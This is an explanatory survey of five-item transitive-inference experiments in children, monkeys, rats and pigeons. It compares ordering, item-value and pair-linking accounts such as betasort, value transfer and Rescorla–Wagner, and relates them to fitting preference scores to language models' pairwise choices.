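# Transitive-inference tests for latent orderings in animals and trained agents

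## The five-item task and what it is meant to reveal

Transitive inference is choosing correctly between two items the learner has never encountered together, when their order follows from other comparisons. For example, someone who hears that Anna is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carl, can work out that Anna is taller than Carl. The term describes only the learner's choice and does not imply conscious reasoning. Psychologists have given children problems of this kind for about a century, and since the 1970s they have given animals a wordless version. Researchers now give the same task to artificial neural networks. A related question about AI systems is whether a system's many separate preferences come from one underlying order.

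The usual laboratory version uses five arbitrary items, such as colours, patterns or smells, and the experimenter gives each a hidden rank from A to E. The learner trains only on the four pairs of neighbours, called the premise pairs. Choosing A over B, B over C, C over D, or D over E earns a reward, and the opposite choices earn nothing. Once the learner reliably chooses the rewarded item in all four pairs, the experimenter presents B with D for the first time.

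### Why three items are too few

A three-item series would be simpler. Experimenters would train an animal to choose A over B and B over C, then test it on A against C. Pigeons and rats do choose A. But Allen, in *Transitive inference in animals*, points out that choosing A was always rewarded in training and choosing C never was, so an animal can pass by picking whichever item has been rewarded before.

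With five items there are ten possible pairs. The table sorts them by symbolic distance, the number of ranks between the two items.

| Symbolic distance | Pairs | Premise pairs | Pairs containing A or E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB, BC, CD, DE | all four | AB, DE |
| 2 | AC, BD, CE | none | AC, CE |
| 3 | AD, BE | none | both |
| 4 | AE | none | AE |

Six pairs are new to the learner, and all of them except B against D contain an item that always won or always lost. In the premise pairs, B wins against C and loses to A, while D wins against E and loses to C, so a tally of wins gives no reason to prefer either. An untrained pair that contains neither end item is an interior test pair, and five is the smallest number of items that yields one. Six items yield three (BD, BE and CE) and seven yield six, but longer series are hard to teach. Bryson and Leong (2006), in *Primate errors in transitive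 'inference'*, note that even children who master five items often cannot master seven.

Training only on neighbouring pairs matters as much as the number of items. If training included every pair, A would win more often than B, B more often than C, and so on, and a learner could recover the whole order by counting wins. Jensen, Terrace and Ferrera (2019), in *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning*, therefore treat above-chance choice on interior test pairs as a sign of something beyond plain reward association. Allen is rightly more cautious. The design makes B and D the correct answer equally often, but it pairs them with different items (B appears with A, which always wins), and an animal that makes more mistakes on some pairs than on others will earn its rewards unevenly.

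The task also has a logical gap, because the premise pairs do not determine whether B or D is rewarded when the two are paired. Vasconcelos (2008), in *Transitive inference in non-human animals*, discusses the objection that reward is not a transitive relation. If John likes Jessica and Jessica likes David, nothing follows about John and David. Likewise, if B is rewarded when paired with C, and C when paired with D, it does not follow that B is rewarded when paired with D. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, describe the same gap for neural networks, because a network that learned only the neighbouring pairs would do as well in training as one that learned the whole order. A preference for B over D therefore shows how the learner tends to go beyond its training.

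### Children, then monkeys

The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget held that children cannot make transitive inferences until they acquire the rules of logic, at about seven. In 1971 Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso challenged this with the five-item design. They showed children of four, five and six pairs of coloured rods and asked which was longer or shorter. The same length of each rod was visible, so the children could tell the rods apart only by colour. Once they answered 90% of the premise questions correctly, they had to compare B with D. *Towards a resolution of some outstanding issues in transitive research* (Wright, 2020) reports that even the four-year-olds answered correctly at least 78% of the time. Vasconcelos takes this to mean that the younger children had failed earlier tests because they forgot the premises.

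Wright doubts that the five-item task measures what the three-item task measured. Going from three items to five raises the number of pairs from three to ten, and participants then need repeated training on the premises. Riley and Trabasso, in a later study, spent five days on this training. Wright gave 77 seven-year-olds a three-item task with no training and 44 a five-item task with training, and the three-item group did better. Wright concludes that the long task draws on associative learning and the short one on analytic reasoning. This is a serious objection to using the five-item task to test children's logic. It matters less for the animal work, where the question is what sort of knowledge the training produces.

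Brendan McGonigle and Margaret Chalmers tested squirrel monkeys with this design in 1977, using tins of different colours as the items. Some monkeys were rewarded for choosing the heavier tin in each pair, and others for choosing the lighter one. McGonigle and Chalmers (2006) explain in *Ordering and Executive Functioning as a Window on the Evolution and Development* that weight suited the purpose because a monkey cannot see it. The monkeys learned the four pairs first in the order of the series and then in random order. On test trials either choice earned a reward, so the monkeys could not learn the answer from the test. Seven of the eight monkeys were tested, and they made the transitive choice 90% of the time. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, describe the monkeys' accuracy as comparable to that of four-year-old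 children, and count at least 20 species that have since shown some form of the ability.

In the same study, McGonigle and Chalmers also offered the monkeys three different tins at once, to test an explanation that involves no stored order. A monkey that chose by consulting a stored order should have taken the highest-ranked tin every time. Bryson and Leong report that the monkeys took the highest 78% of the time, the middle one 22% and the lowest 1%. Confusion at seeing three objects might explain the drop, but in 1992 McGonigle and Chalmers tried sets of three in which one tin appeared twice, and performance held up. The first demonstration of transitive inference in an animal therefore also gave reason to doubt the most natural explanation, that the monkeys used a stored order.

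### Distance effects and end effects

Because so many learners choose correctly between B and D, researchers look at results across all the pairs, which repeatedly show two regularities.

In a distance effect, the learner chooses better or faster as symbolic distance grows. Animals often do worst on neighbouring pairs, even though these are the only pairs they have practised. In a reversed distance effect, performance gets worse as the items lie further apart. In an end effect, also called the end-anchor or terminal-item effect, the learner chooses better on pairs that contain the first or last item.

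In a short series, the effect of the end items is easy to confuse with a distance effect. An animal that always picks A, always avoids E, and otherwise guesses would average 75% correct at distance 1 (AB and DE right, BC and CD at chance), 83% at distance 2, and 100% at distances 3 and 4. These averages look like a smooth distance effect, even though the animal doesn't know the order of B, C and D. Vasconcelos recommends comparing interior pairs that share their higher item, such as BD, BE and BF in a seven-item series.

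### Four accounts of what the learner has learned

According to the ordering account, the learner stores all the items as positions on one internal scale. According to the item-value account, each item has a strength built from its own history of reward, and no order is stored. According to the pair-linking account, the learner keeps the trained pairs separate and joins them step by step when it has to choose, so it picks B over D because B beats C and C beats D. According to the learned-ranking account, the newest of the four, ordinary training on pairs gives each item a score as a by-product, so ranking needs no special mechanism.

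*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes ordering from linking by when the learner does the computation. A learner that has already assembled the items into a stored order can answer each question with a single comparison, however far apart the items are, while a learner that links pairs has to connect them at the moment of choice, which takes more steps when the items are farther apart.

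Much of the animal literature divides explanations into only "cognitive" and "associative", but the second label covers two different kinds of model. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, apply it both to value transfer, in which B gains strength from appearing beside A, and to a model in which the animal treats B against D as if it were one of its trained pairs. In value transfer, the animal associates each item with reward, so each item ends up with a numerical value, and these values determine the choice in every possible pairing. In the second model, items need not have such values, and the choice depends on which trained pairs the animal recalls. An experiment can therefore refute either model without refuting the other.

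Item values also put the items in order, since the items can be ranked by strength. Colombo and Scarf remark that such rankings predict choices on any pair very accurately. The item-value account differs from the ordering account because a strength built from reward should change when the reward changes, while a position in a series need not.

### Looking for an order among values

McGonigle and Chalmers also caution that a child who finds yellow nicer than blue, and blue nicer than red, will tend to prefer yellow to red without using logic, simply by relying on a private scale of niceness. Training an animal on what "wins" may build such a scale. This complicates the study of animal reasoning, but the scale is what a researcher would want to find when studying what an AI system values.

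A neural network consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the network's outputs score well. The parameters don't include a written list of goals, so researchers have to infer any values or goals the network has, which are therefore called "latent". A latent value would be an internal quantity that differs between options roughly as a score does, and on which the network's choices depend. A latent goal would be an outcome with a high latent value, so that the network's actions in different situations tend to bring it about.

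One way to do so is utility elicitation: ask a model for many pairwise choices and fit one score to each option. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed language models (networks trained on text) two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer. They also swapped the order of the two options and pooled the answers, which turns each comparison into a probability. The fitted model treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and gives the probability of choosing x over y as

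P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts the scaled gap into a probability between 0 and 1. With equal variances, the wider the gap between two means, the more one-sided the choice. A distance effect is therefore built into the equation, and finding one in the fitted scores would be no discovery. The informative part is how well a single set of scores fits all the answers.

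Because choices are noisy, they can fit an ordering more or less closely. Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter standard. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, if it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

The main safeguard of the five-item task is that the experimenter knows which pairs of tins the monkey has seen. Elicitation lacks this safeguard because nobody who questions a commercial language model knows its training text that well, and the text may have contained the supposedly new comparison many times.

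Researchers can also fit a simple model, called a probe, to the network's internal activity to read out a quantity such as rank. If the probe still works on items left out of the fitting, the activity contains information about rank, though the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can steer the network by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity and checking whether its behaviour changes. If adding the supposed "higher rank" direction makes the network choose an option more often, that direction can influence the choice.

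It also matters whether a network learns the ranking in its weights or in context, because Geerts and colleagues found that the two kinds of learning can generalise quite differently. In-weights learning stores knowledge in the parameters during training, while in-context learning takes it from the text or examples in the network's input. Geerts and colleagues built both versions of the task with seven images of handwritten characters. The ranking stayed fixed throughout training in the in-weights version, while in the in-context version every sequence had a new ranking and presented the neighbouring pairs just before the question. A laboratory monkey resembles the in-weights case, since nothing it sees at the test restates the premises. A language model can resemble either case, since it may have acquired a preference in training or may be following a list of priorities that a user has just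 typed.

A single order is useful in practice because a few comparisons can settle many pairs. Allen cites a baboon troop of 80, in which 3,160 pairs can meet. If rank is linear, 79 comparisons between animals adjacent in rank fix the order of every pair. For the 500 outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues, 499 such comparisons would fix all 124,750 pairs. A single order can also tolerate some error. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for one by requiring that choices agree with it at least half the time or, more strictly, nine times in ten. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that scores fitted to some of a model's choices predicted held-out choices with about 94% accuracy on average, although the paper's main subject is the gap between such scores and what models later do.

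Suppose an agent, in testing, puts honesty above finishing its task, and finishing its task above saving money. If both choices come from a single ranking, its developers can expect it to put honesty above saving money too, even though they haven't tested that pair. If it learned the two preferences separately, without connecting them, the developers can't predict the third choice from the first two.

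## The view that the learner stores one ordering

The ordering account began with measurements of response time. In the 1970s Trabasso and Riley trained children and adults on neighbouring pairs from a six-item series and timed their answers. People answered faster the further apart the items were, and they answered interior pairs they had never seen, such as B against D, faster than interior pairs they had practised. If they had been linking separate pairs, the unseen pairs should have taken longer, because linking takes extra steps. Trabasso and Riley concluded that people assemble the items into a single line during training, fixing the ends first and working inwards, and afterwards compare positions on that line.

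People might use language to learn the ordering, since they can name the items and recite them. Monkeys can't, which is one reason Herbert Terrace, Greg Jensen and Vincent Ferrera of Columbia University have used rhesus macaques to argue for this view. They hold the spatial coding hypothesis, which is that an animal treats each reward as evidence about where an item belongs in the list, and that its memory of the list resembles a one-dimensional map.

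In an early test, *Transitive Inference in Rats* (1994), rats learned five premise pairs among six scented boxes. Some rats always met the boxes in a line that matched the hidden order, while others met them in shifting positions or in a circle. Only the rats trained with the line later preferred B to D in a different setting. The line evidently helped, but it can't be necessary, because Dusek and Eichenbaum's rats (1997) chose correctly between odours that had no fixed places.

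### Noisy positions on a line

The simplest form of the account gives each item a position on a line and adds error. When two items appear, the learner recalls each position slightly wrongly and chooses whichever seems higher. Jensen, Altschul and colleagues (2013), in *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, assume that the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve of the same width for every item. The chance of a correct choice is then

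P(correct) = Φ( d × s / (σ√2) ),

where d is the symbolic distance, s the spacing between neighbours, σ the noise in one position, and Φ the cumulative probability of the normal curve. The √2 is there because both positions are uncertain, so the error in the gap between them has variance σ² + σ². With spacing 1, the equation gives these values:

| Symbolic distance | Noise 1 | Noise 3 |
|---|---|---|
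| 1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.83 |

The distance effect follows directly. The wider the gap, the less often the two errors are large enough to reverse it.

*Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* (Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues, 2015) reports that macaques trained on neighbouring pairs were still close to chance on the interior ones when training ended, yet were above chance on untrained interior pairs as soon as these appeared. The monkeys could not have worked out B over D from B over C and C over D, because they had not learned those pairs well. A stored ordering helps explain the result, since an animal with only a rough sense of each item's position can fail to separate B from C and still place B well above F.

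The equation does not produce an end effect by itself, since with equal noise and equal spacing it gives AB the same accuracy as BC, 0.76. One way to produce the effect is to make the end items' positions more precise. If A has noise 0.5 and B has noise 1, accuracy on AB rises to 0.81. Another is to space the ends more widely, and a gap of 1.5 between A and B gives 0.86. A third is to leave the line as it is and add a habit of taking A and avoiding E, which the animal could learn from reward alone. None of these changes affects pairs among B, C and D, so the account's own prediction is that accuracy on these interior pairs should still grow with distance.

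Jensen and Altschul's team also used the equation in reverse, to convert accuracy on each pair into a distance on the line. Three monkeys each learned 34 new nine-item lists, with every possible pair shown four times. The items came out evenly spaced whichever item the team measured from, as expected if the monkeys had learned the line well. But counting wins would produce the same spacing, because training covered every pair, so the result can't show that the monkeys inferred the order.

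Jensen and colleagues concede that the two models differ only in wording if "associative strength" replaces "linear position" and the strengths have the same normal error. With equal variances and evenly spaced means, the positional equation is also the one that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices. It describes a finished scale but does not explain how the scale formed. For Jensen and colleagues, the real dispute is about learning, particularly whether feedback can change the standing of an item that is not present.

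### How betasort builds the order

Betasort, the algorithm in the 2015 paper, stores four numbers for each item. Two, U and L, hold the evidence that the item belongs near the top and near the bottom, respectively, of a scale from 0 to 1. The item's estimated position is V = U / (U + L), so an item with U = 20 and L = 10 sits at about 0.67. An item with U = 2 and L = 1 has the same estimated position, but with much less certainty. Together, U and L define a beta distribution, a curve over the scale that narrows as evidence accumulates. The other two numbers, R and N, count the rewarded and unrewarded trials on which the item appeared, whether or not the learner chose it.

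The algorithm chooses by drawing a random value from each visible item's curve and picking the item with the larger value. A noise parameter sets the fraction of trials on which it picks at random instead. A new item has a flat curve, so early choices are guesses.

The algorithm then discounts old evidence by multiplying every stored number by a recall parameter below 1. At 0.9, for instance, U = 20 and L = 10 become 18 and 9, so the item's position stays the same but becomes less certain. U and L shrink faster for items whose recent trials went unrewarded, so the algorithm revises an order sooner if it produces mistakes.

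After a correct choice, the algorithm adds one unit of evidence to every item in the list, divided between U and L in the proportion they already have. This makes the items' estimated positions more certain without changing them. After a wrong choice, the algorithm adds 1 to L for the item it chose and 1 to U for the item it should have chosen. Among the items that were not on the screen, those positioned above the pair gain 1 in U, those below it gain 1 in L, and those in between gain one unit divided as before.

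Jensen and colleagues illustrate this with a trial on a seven-item list in which the algorithm wrongly picks E over C. The table shows the steps of such a trial in round numbers, starting after the old evidence has faded.

| Item | U and L before | Position before | Evidence added | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 1 | 0.88 | 1 to U | 0.89 |
| B | 6, 2 | 0.75 | 1 to U | 0.78 |
| C (correct) | 5, 3 | 0.63 | 1 to U | 0.67 |
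| D | 4, 4 | 0.50 | ½ to each | 0.50 |
| E (chosen) | 3, 5 | 0.38 | 1 to L | 0.33 |
| F | 2, 6 | 0.25 | 1 to L | 0.22 |
| G | 1, 7 | 0.13 | 1 to L | 0.11 |

C and E move apart, and A and B also move up, which keeps C from passing them. If the algorithm moved only C and E, and no evidence faded between errors, five such errors in a row would move C past B.

The same mechanism protects the order when one pair appears far more often than the rest. In one simulation, the algorithm learned the list and then had 200 trials of F against G alone. Rewards for choosing F did not raise F's position, because correct choices leave all positions unchanged. Occasional wrong choices of G raised F, but also A to E. When Jensen and colleagues removed the updates to items not shown on a trial, F rose out of its correct place in the order.

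The protection has a drawback under other settings. In their 2019 comparison of six models, Jensen and colleagues fitted betasort to data from a monkey called Hubble, and the fit implied that about half the stored evidence faded on every trial. With that much forgetting, a long run of trials pairing F with G squeezed A to F together near the top of the scale, and simulated accuracy on pairs without G fell to chance. The correct order reappeared within 20 trials of mixed testing, so a learner of this kind would still have the order in memory even when it failed a test of it.

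Betasort is a fair answer to the common criticism that the ordering account requires too much memory, because its memory grows in proportion to the number of items. For a troop of 80 baboons, it would store 320 numbers, about a tenth as many as storing a separate entry for every pair.

### How well it fits

The 2015 study compared betasort with a version that doesn't update unseen items and with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward each item brings. Three macaques learned a new seven-item list in each session, with 240 trials on neighbouring pairs and then tests on all 21 pairs. Nineteen students did a shorter version.

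Q-learning stayed at chance on every pair without an end item. The reduced version of betasort, which lacks unseen updates, showed a weak distance effect but stayed below 60% on the interior test pairs. At the first test, betasort's accuracy differed reliably from the monkeys' on 5 of the 21 pairs, compared with 6 for the reduced version and 9 for Q-learning. For the students, the counts were 9, 12 and 13. The difference between 5 and 6 pairs is small, but a statistical comparison of the overall fit to the monkeys' choices favours betasort over the reduced version by odds of about 3,000 to 1.

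Betasort overestimated how well monkeys do on neighbouring pairs during training and underestimated how well students do. Jensen and colleagues suspect that the students also memorised the pairs by rote, which would mean that a stored order was only part of what they used. The researchers claim only that animals use positions on something like a line and update the positions of items they can't see, not that animals run betasort.

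The monkeys had also spent more than six months on a version of the task that presented all pairs, with the correct choice always set by a list, so they may have come to expect that any new set of pictures forms a list. Betasort has that expectation built in, since it starts with a single scale and places every item on it. The algorithm explains how a learner could work out the order of the items, but it doesn't explain how a learner discovers that the items are ordered.

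Betasort did less well in the 2019 comparison, where a simpler model, RL-Elo, fitted Hubble's choices best overall. RL-Elo uses the rating system from chess. Each item has one score, which rises after a win and falls after a loss, and a surprising result changes it more than an expected one. Both models produced a distance effect. RL-Elo also produced an end effect, but betasort showed no clear one, and after further testing on all pairs it did worse on pairs with end items, which real animals don't do. Betasort did better at describing the first block of testing, when the monkey first saw the untrained pairs. RL-Elo updates only the two items shown, and long runs of a single pair disrupted it much as they disrupted Q-learning.

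Researchers still use betasort for comparison. *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input* (2026) includes a version that pushes the unseen items outwards after every pair shown, not only after an error.

### What a stored order should make possible

An animal that remembers the positions of items should be able to combine lists as well as choose between two items. If it learns one list from A to E and another from F to J, and then learns that E beats F, it should place the whole second list below the first. Monkeys behave as if the lists had joined. A learner that stored only a value for each item would change only the values of E and F. A learner that linked pairs could also join the lists, by following the links from D through E and F to G.

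An item's position should also carry over to choices between items that no chain of pairs connects. Monkeys that have learned the two lists separately tend to favour G, second in its list, over D, fourth in the other. Linked pairs can't explain this preference, because no pair connects the lists. Item values might explain it, since G has appeared beside F, which was always the correct choice. Macaques in the 2013 study also used an order learned from pairs to help them touch the same pictures in sequence.

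Experiments with misleading rewards distinguish the two rival accounts in the other direction. In 2017, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues found that macaques still learned the full list after first seeing only F against G, with F always rewarded. In *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues found that macaques learned to choose by rank even when choosing by reward size would have led to wrong choices. Both results count against simple item values, though a learner that stores each pair separately could still produce the first. The ordering account has the advantage of predicting the whole set of results.

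Existing algorithms based on this view fall short of its promise. None of the six models in the 2019 comparison reproduced how learners join lists, and betasort has no step that shifts a whole list as a block. No one has directly observed learners updating the positions of unseen items, either. In monkeys, neuroscientists have recorded neurons whose activity varies with rank, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how recordings or brain scans could detect a change in the stored position of a picture that isn't on the screen.

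### When an ordering counts as reasoning

An animal that stores an order may or may not be reasoning. Allen, a philosopher, thinks a general definition of reasoning won't settle the question, because cognitive explanations resemble one another in various ways without sharing a single defining feature. He instead proposes a criterion for this one task. An explanation of transitive inference is cognitive if it appeals to a "retrievable unified representation" of the whole series, which the animal uses as a template for judging any pair. An engineer would build such a system differently from one that only links stimuli to actions with various strengths.

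Allen deliberately sets a modest standard, which an animal can meet even if its memory holds only short series, or only series of a certain kind, such as social ranks. He also rejects the assumption that an associative explanation should be preferred by default whenever it can fit the data. Computers store and consult ordered lists, so an ordering is no less mechanical than the associations that some psychologists prefer for being plainly mechanical.

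Critics reply that the behaviour doesn't require a template. Allen himself describes a simple neural network, trained by De Lillo and colleagues to correct its errors, that preferred B to D and showed both distance and end effects. De Lillo and colleagues take this to mean that the five-item task may be unsuited to detecting the skills that underlie inference. The reply succeeds against anyone who infers reasoning from the choice of B alone, but it is less decisive against Allen's definition, because a network could contain a unified ordering that nobody designed into it.

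RL-Elo shows that the definition needs to be more precise. Its scores cover the whole series and determine which item in any pair ranks higher, so they look like a template. But Jensen and colleagues note that the model doesn't distinguish an item's rank from the preference for choosing it. If "retrievable" means that the animal can use the order for another purpose, a score that only drives choices isn't retrievable, and a test made up entirely of choices between two items can't establish whether an animal's ordering is.

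Allen answers the question of whether animals reason or associate with "perhaps 'Both'". He relies on Dusek and Eichenbaum's experiment, in which rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, could still learn the premise pairs but did worse than intact rats at choosing between B and D, which they had not been trained on as a pair. So knowing the premise pairs isn't enough to produce the untrained choice. Dusek and Eichenbaum suggest that the hippocampus represents the orderly relations among the items. But the damage would have the same effect if the hippocampus stored no order and joined the separate pairs when the rat had to choose.

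## The view that each item carries its own reward history

On the item-value account, an item grows stronger when choosing it brings food and weaker when it doesn't, and the animal tends to choose the stronger item in any pair. Vasconcelos argues that this is all an animal needs for transitive inference. Chimpanzees, monkeys, rats, pigeons, crows and jays all learn from reward, and all have chosen B over D. Vasconcelos reports strong evidence for this preference in 14 of 21 experiments in which the pairs of a five-item series were trained together, and pigeons often did as well as monkeys.

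B and D are the correct choice equally often in training, so counting how often each was correct cannot explain a preference for B. Supporters of the account explain the preference either by assuming that value spreads from one item to the item paired with it or by looking at which rewards the animal actually collects.

### Value that spreads to a partner

In 1991, von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues trained six pigeons on pairs drawn from five shapes, labelled A to E, each white on a black background (*Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons*). Two birds failed to learn the pairs. The other four chose B over D on 87.5% of test trials, although neither choice earned food.

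The team explained this with value transfer theory, which holds that a losing item picks up part of the value of the winning item beside it. B loses to A, which always wins. D loses to C, which wins only half the time and so has less value to pass on. In symbols,

V(item) = R(item) + a × V(the item that beats it),

where R is the value that an item earns from its own rewards and a is the fraction that passes across, somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The table works through an illustrative case in which one fifth passes across. R is 1 for an item that always wins, 0.5 for one that wins half the time and 0 for one that never wins.

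| Item | Own value | Transferred value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.13 | 0.63 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.13 | 0.13 |

If accuracy grows with the gap in value, these numbers produce the usual end effect and distance effect. The gaps for AB and DE are 0.30 and 0.50, against 0.06 for BC and 0.01 for CD, so accuracy is higher on the end pairs. Accuracy also rises with distance, because the average gap grows from 0.22 at distance 1 to 0.32, 0.47 and 0.87 at distances 2, 3 and 4. Most of that growth comes from A and E. Among the interior items, B differs from C by 0.06 and from D by 0.07, so the theory predicts only a slight distance effect there.

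The theory also predicted that adding an item at each end of the series would turn DE, the pigeons' best pair in the five-item series, into their worst. Choosing E over a new item, F, would be rewarded, so E would gain value of its own. If one fifth of each item's value passes to the item below it, the gap between D and E shrinks from 0.50 to less than 0.001. Von Fersen and colleagues added F below E and another item above A, and DE did become the hardest pair. Any account with an end effect would predict some drop, because E is no longer an end item. But the pigeons also did worse on DE than on AB, the matching pair near the top, and a mental line built inwards from both ends would not produce that asymmetry. The result comes from only four birds.

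Zentall and Sherburne looked for the transfer directly in 1994, in an experiment that Zentall (2023) recounts in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*. They taught pigeons to choose A over B and C over D. Choosing A always brought food, choosing C brought it half the time, and choosing B or D never did, yet the pigeons preferred B to D. Vasconcelos suggests that a pigeon often looks at B and then at A just before it eats, so B becomes a sign of A and, indirectly, of food. Aitken (1999), in *Alternative accounts are preferable to value transfer theory*, disputes this reading of later experiments with a similar design.

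Steirn and colleagues produced the preference for B over D without a transitive series. They trained pigeons to choose A over B, A over E, E over C, and C over D. This training doesn't establish an order between B and D, but the pigeons preferred B, which had been paired with A, the item that was always correct. Vasconcelos counts this as evidence for the theory. However, a learner that infers an ordering might make the same choice, since B is one step below A and D is three steps below it.

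*Transitive inference in pigeons* controlled for value transfer and showed that it was not necessary. Zentall explains that in one condition A brought food about as often as C did, so B and D should have gained equally from their partners, but the pigeons still preferred B.

The theory also has difficulty explaining results from training the pairs one at a time. If one fifth of the rewarded item's value passes to the other item, training on AB alone gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0.2. Training on BC alone then rewards B every time, which raises its value to 1.2, above A's. Vasconcelos points out that the theory predicts a reversed ranking by the end of such training, yet pigeons trained this way still choose B over D.

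### Strength shaped by errors

Couvillon and Bitterman proposed in 1992 that the animal's own mistakes can make B stronger than D, without any transfer. In their model the animal chooses according to relative strength:

P(X over Y) = V(X) / (V(X) + V(Y)).

Only the chosen item then changes. Wynne (1995), in *Reinforcement accounts for transitive inference performance*, uses a standard learning rule for the change:

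- after a reward, V becomes V + u(1 − V)
- after no reward, V becomes V − dV

Here u and d set the speed of learning. With both at 0.1, a strength of 0.6 rises to 0.64 after a reward and falls to 0.54 after a mistake.

A pigeon's mistakes give B and D different reward histories, as a count of rewards shows. Suppose the pigeon has 100 trials with each pair and makes 10 errors on AB, 25 on BC, 25 on CD and 10 on DE.

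| Item | Rewarded choices | Unrewarded choices | Share rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 75 | 10 | 88% |
| C | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| D | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| E | 0 | 10 | 0% |

The experimenter's schedule is the same for B and D, but the pigeon's experience of them differs. Choosing B goes unrewarded only when A is present, and A is so attractive that the pigeon rarely makes that mistake. Choosing D goes unrewarded when C is present, and the pigeon makes that mistake more often because C is less attractive than A. Wynne uses the term "protection from value loss" for this effect, in which an attractive item keeps the animal from wrongly choosing its partner, so the partner keeps its value.

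The choice rule also explains why an untrained pair can be easier than a trained one. If a pigeon chooses B over C 70% of the time, B must be 7/3 times as strong as C. If it also chooses C over D 70% of the time, C is 7/3 times as strong as D. B is then 49/9 times as strong as D, and the pigeon should choose B over D 84% of the time. This is a distance effect, and it satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. The rule also produces an end effect. E never earns a reward, so its strength falls towards zero and DE becomes easy.

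If choices depend only on the items' strengths and a learner does better than chance on every trained pair, the strengths must already run in order from A to E. The learner will then do better than chance on every untrained pair too. On this view, the learner makes no separate inference at the test.

A learner that tracks each item's reward history separately may never get the items' strengths into the right order. Bond, Wei and Kamil (2010), in *Cognitive Representation in Transitive Inference*, simulated a simplified version with seven items, in which an item's strength was the share of its recent choices that earned a reward. From A to G, the strengths were 1.00, 0.77, 0.27, 0.35, 0.21, 0.43 and 0. F gained strength because choosing it over G was rewarded, and the model then wrongly chose it over E. The simulation chose B over D 68% of the time but C over F only 38%. The western scrub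 jays in the same study showed a similar zigzag in their accuracy on the trained pairs, so the model's errors may partly resemble the birds' own.

Wynne's rule, which adjusts strength gradually, did better. Wynne ran it through the 27,000 trials of von Fersen and colleagues' experiments, and it reproduced the distance and end effects. But the best fit required mistakes to change strength 50 times as fast as rewards did, which made the outcome depend on the order of training. If training starts with AB, B loses some strength, then C falls below B, and so on down the series. If training starts with DE, E loses strength first, then D, C and B each sink to about the same level, so B and D end up about equal. In the experiments of Steirn and colleagues, however, pigeons chose B over D on 82% to 90% of tests after either order.

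Wynne therefore turned to the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of conditioning in which an item shares credit with its surroundings. Writing Z for whatever is present on every trial, such as the test box, the rules are

- after a reward, V(X) becomes V(X) + β(1 − [V(X) + V(Z)])
- after no reward, V(X) becomes V(X) − β[V(X) + V(Z)]

The model computes X's share of the total strength, r = (V(X) + V(Z)) / (V(X) + V(Y) + 2V(Z)), and converts it into a probability of choosing X, 1 / (1 + e^(−α(2r − 1))). Wynne set β to 0.20 and α to 11 to fit von Fersen and colleagues' pigeons. Without any change to these settings, the model also predicted a preference for B in Steirn's pigeons after both orders of training, which is some of the best evidence for the account.

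Von Fersen and colleagues also closed their seven-item series into a loop by rewarding the lowest item when it appeared beside the highest. No set of strengths can put every item above the next one in a loop, so both value transfer theory and the Rescorla–Wagner model predicted failure on the trained pairs. Two of the four pigeons nevertheless scored above chance on those pairs, though they fell to chance on untrained ones. Wynne's final model adds configural values, which belong to an item in a particular pair, so B can have one configural value beside A and another beside C. These values can support correct choices on any set of trained pairs, including a loop. An untrained pair has no configural values, so the animal's choices there depend only on item strengths, which the loop makes equal. Vasconcelos considers such mixed models the most successful, although they are no longer purely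 item-value models.

### Unequal learning from winners and losers

Ciranka, Linde-Domingo and colleagues tested the account in people in *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* (2022). Participants learned a hidden order of eight pictures by trial and error. In one experiment, 17 people received feedback on every pair. In three others, 128 people received feedback only on neighbouring pairs, and they chose correctly on the remaining pairs about 70% of the time. The team excluded another 46 participants who hadn't learned well enough.

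In the team's model every picture starts with a value Q of 0. Feedback raises the winner's value and lowers the loser's:

- the winner's value becomes Q + α⁺(1 − d − Q)
- the loser's value becomes Q + α⁻(−1 + d − Q)

The term d is the winner's lead over the loser before the trial, multiplied by a constant η. An expected win therefore changes the values less than an upset does. Without d, the model learns only about the ends of the series, because the middle pictures win and lose equally often.

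In simulations with feedback on every pair, the model did best when the values of winners and losers changed at the same rate. With feedback only on neighbours, it did best when only the winners' values changed, or only the losers'. The second result follows from the equations. If only winners' values change and feedback is always truthful, the lowest picture, H, never wins and stays at 0. Every other picture's value rises until the quantity in brackets reaches zero, at (1 + η × the value of the picture below) / (1 + η). With η at 8, as in the simulations, G settles at 0.11, F at 0.21, E at 0.30, and so on up to A at 0.56. If losers' values change too, each middle picture's losses counteract its wins, and D and E settle only 0.04 apart instead of 0.08.

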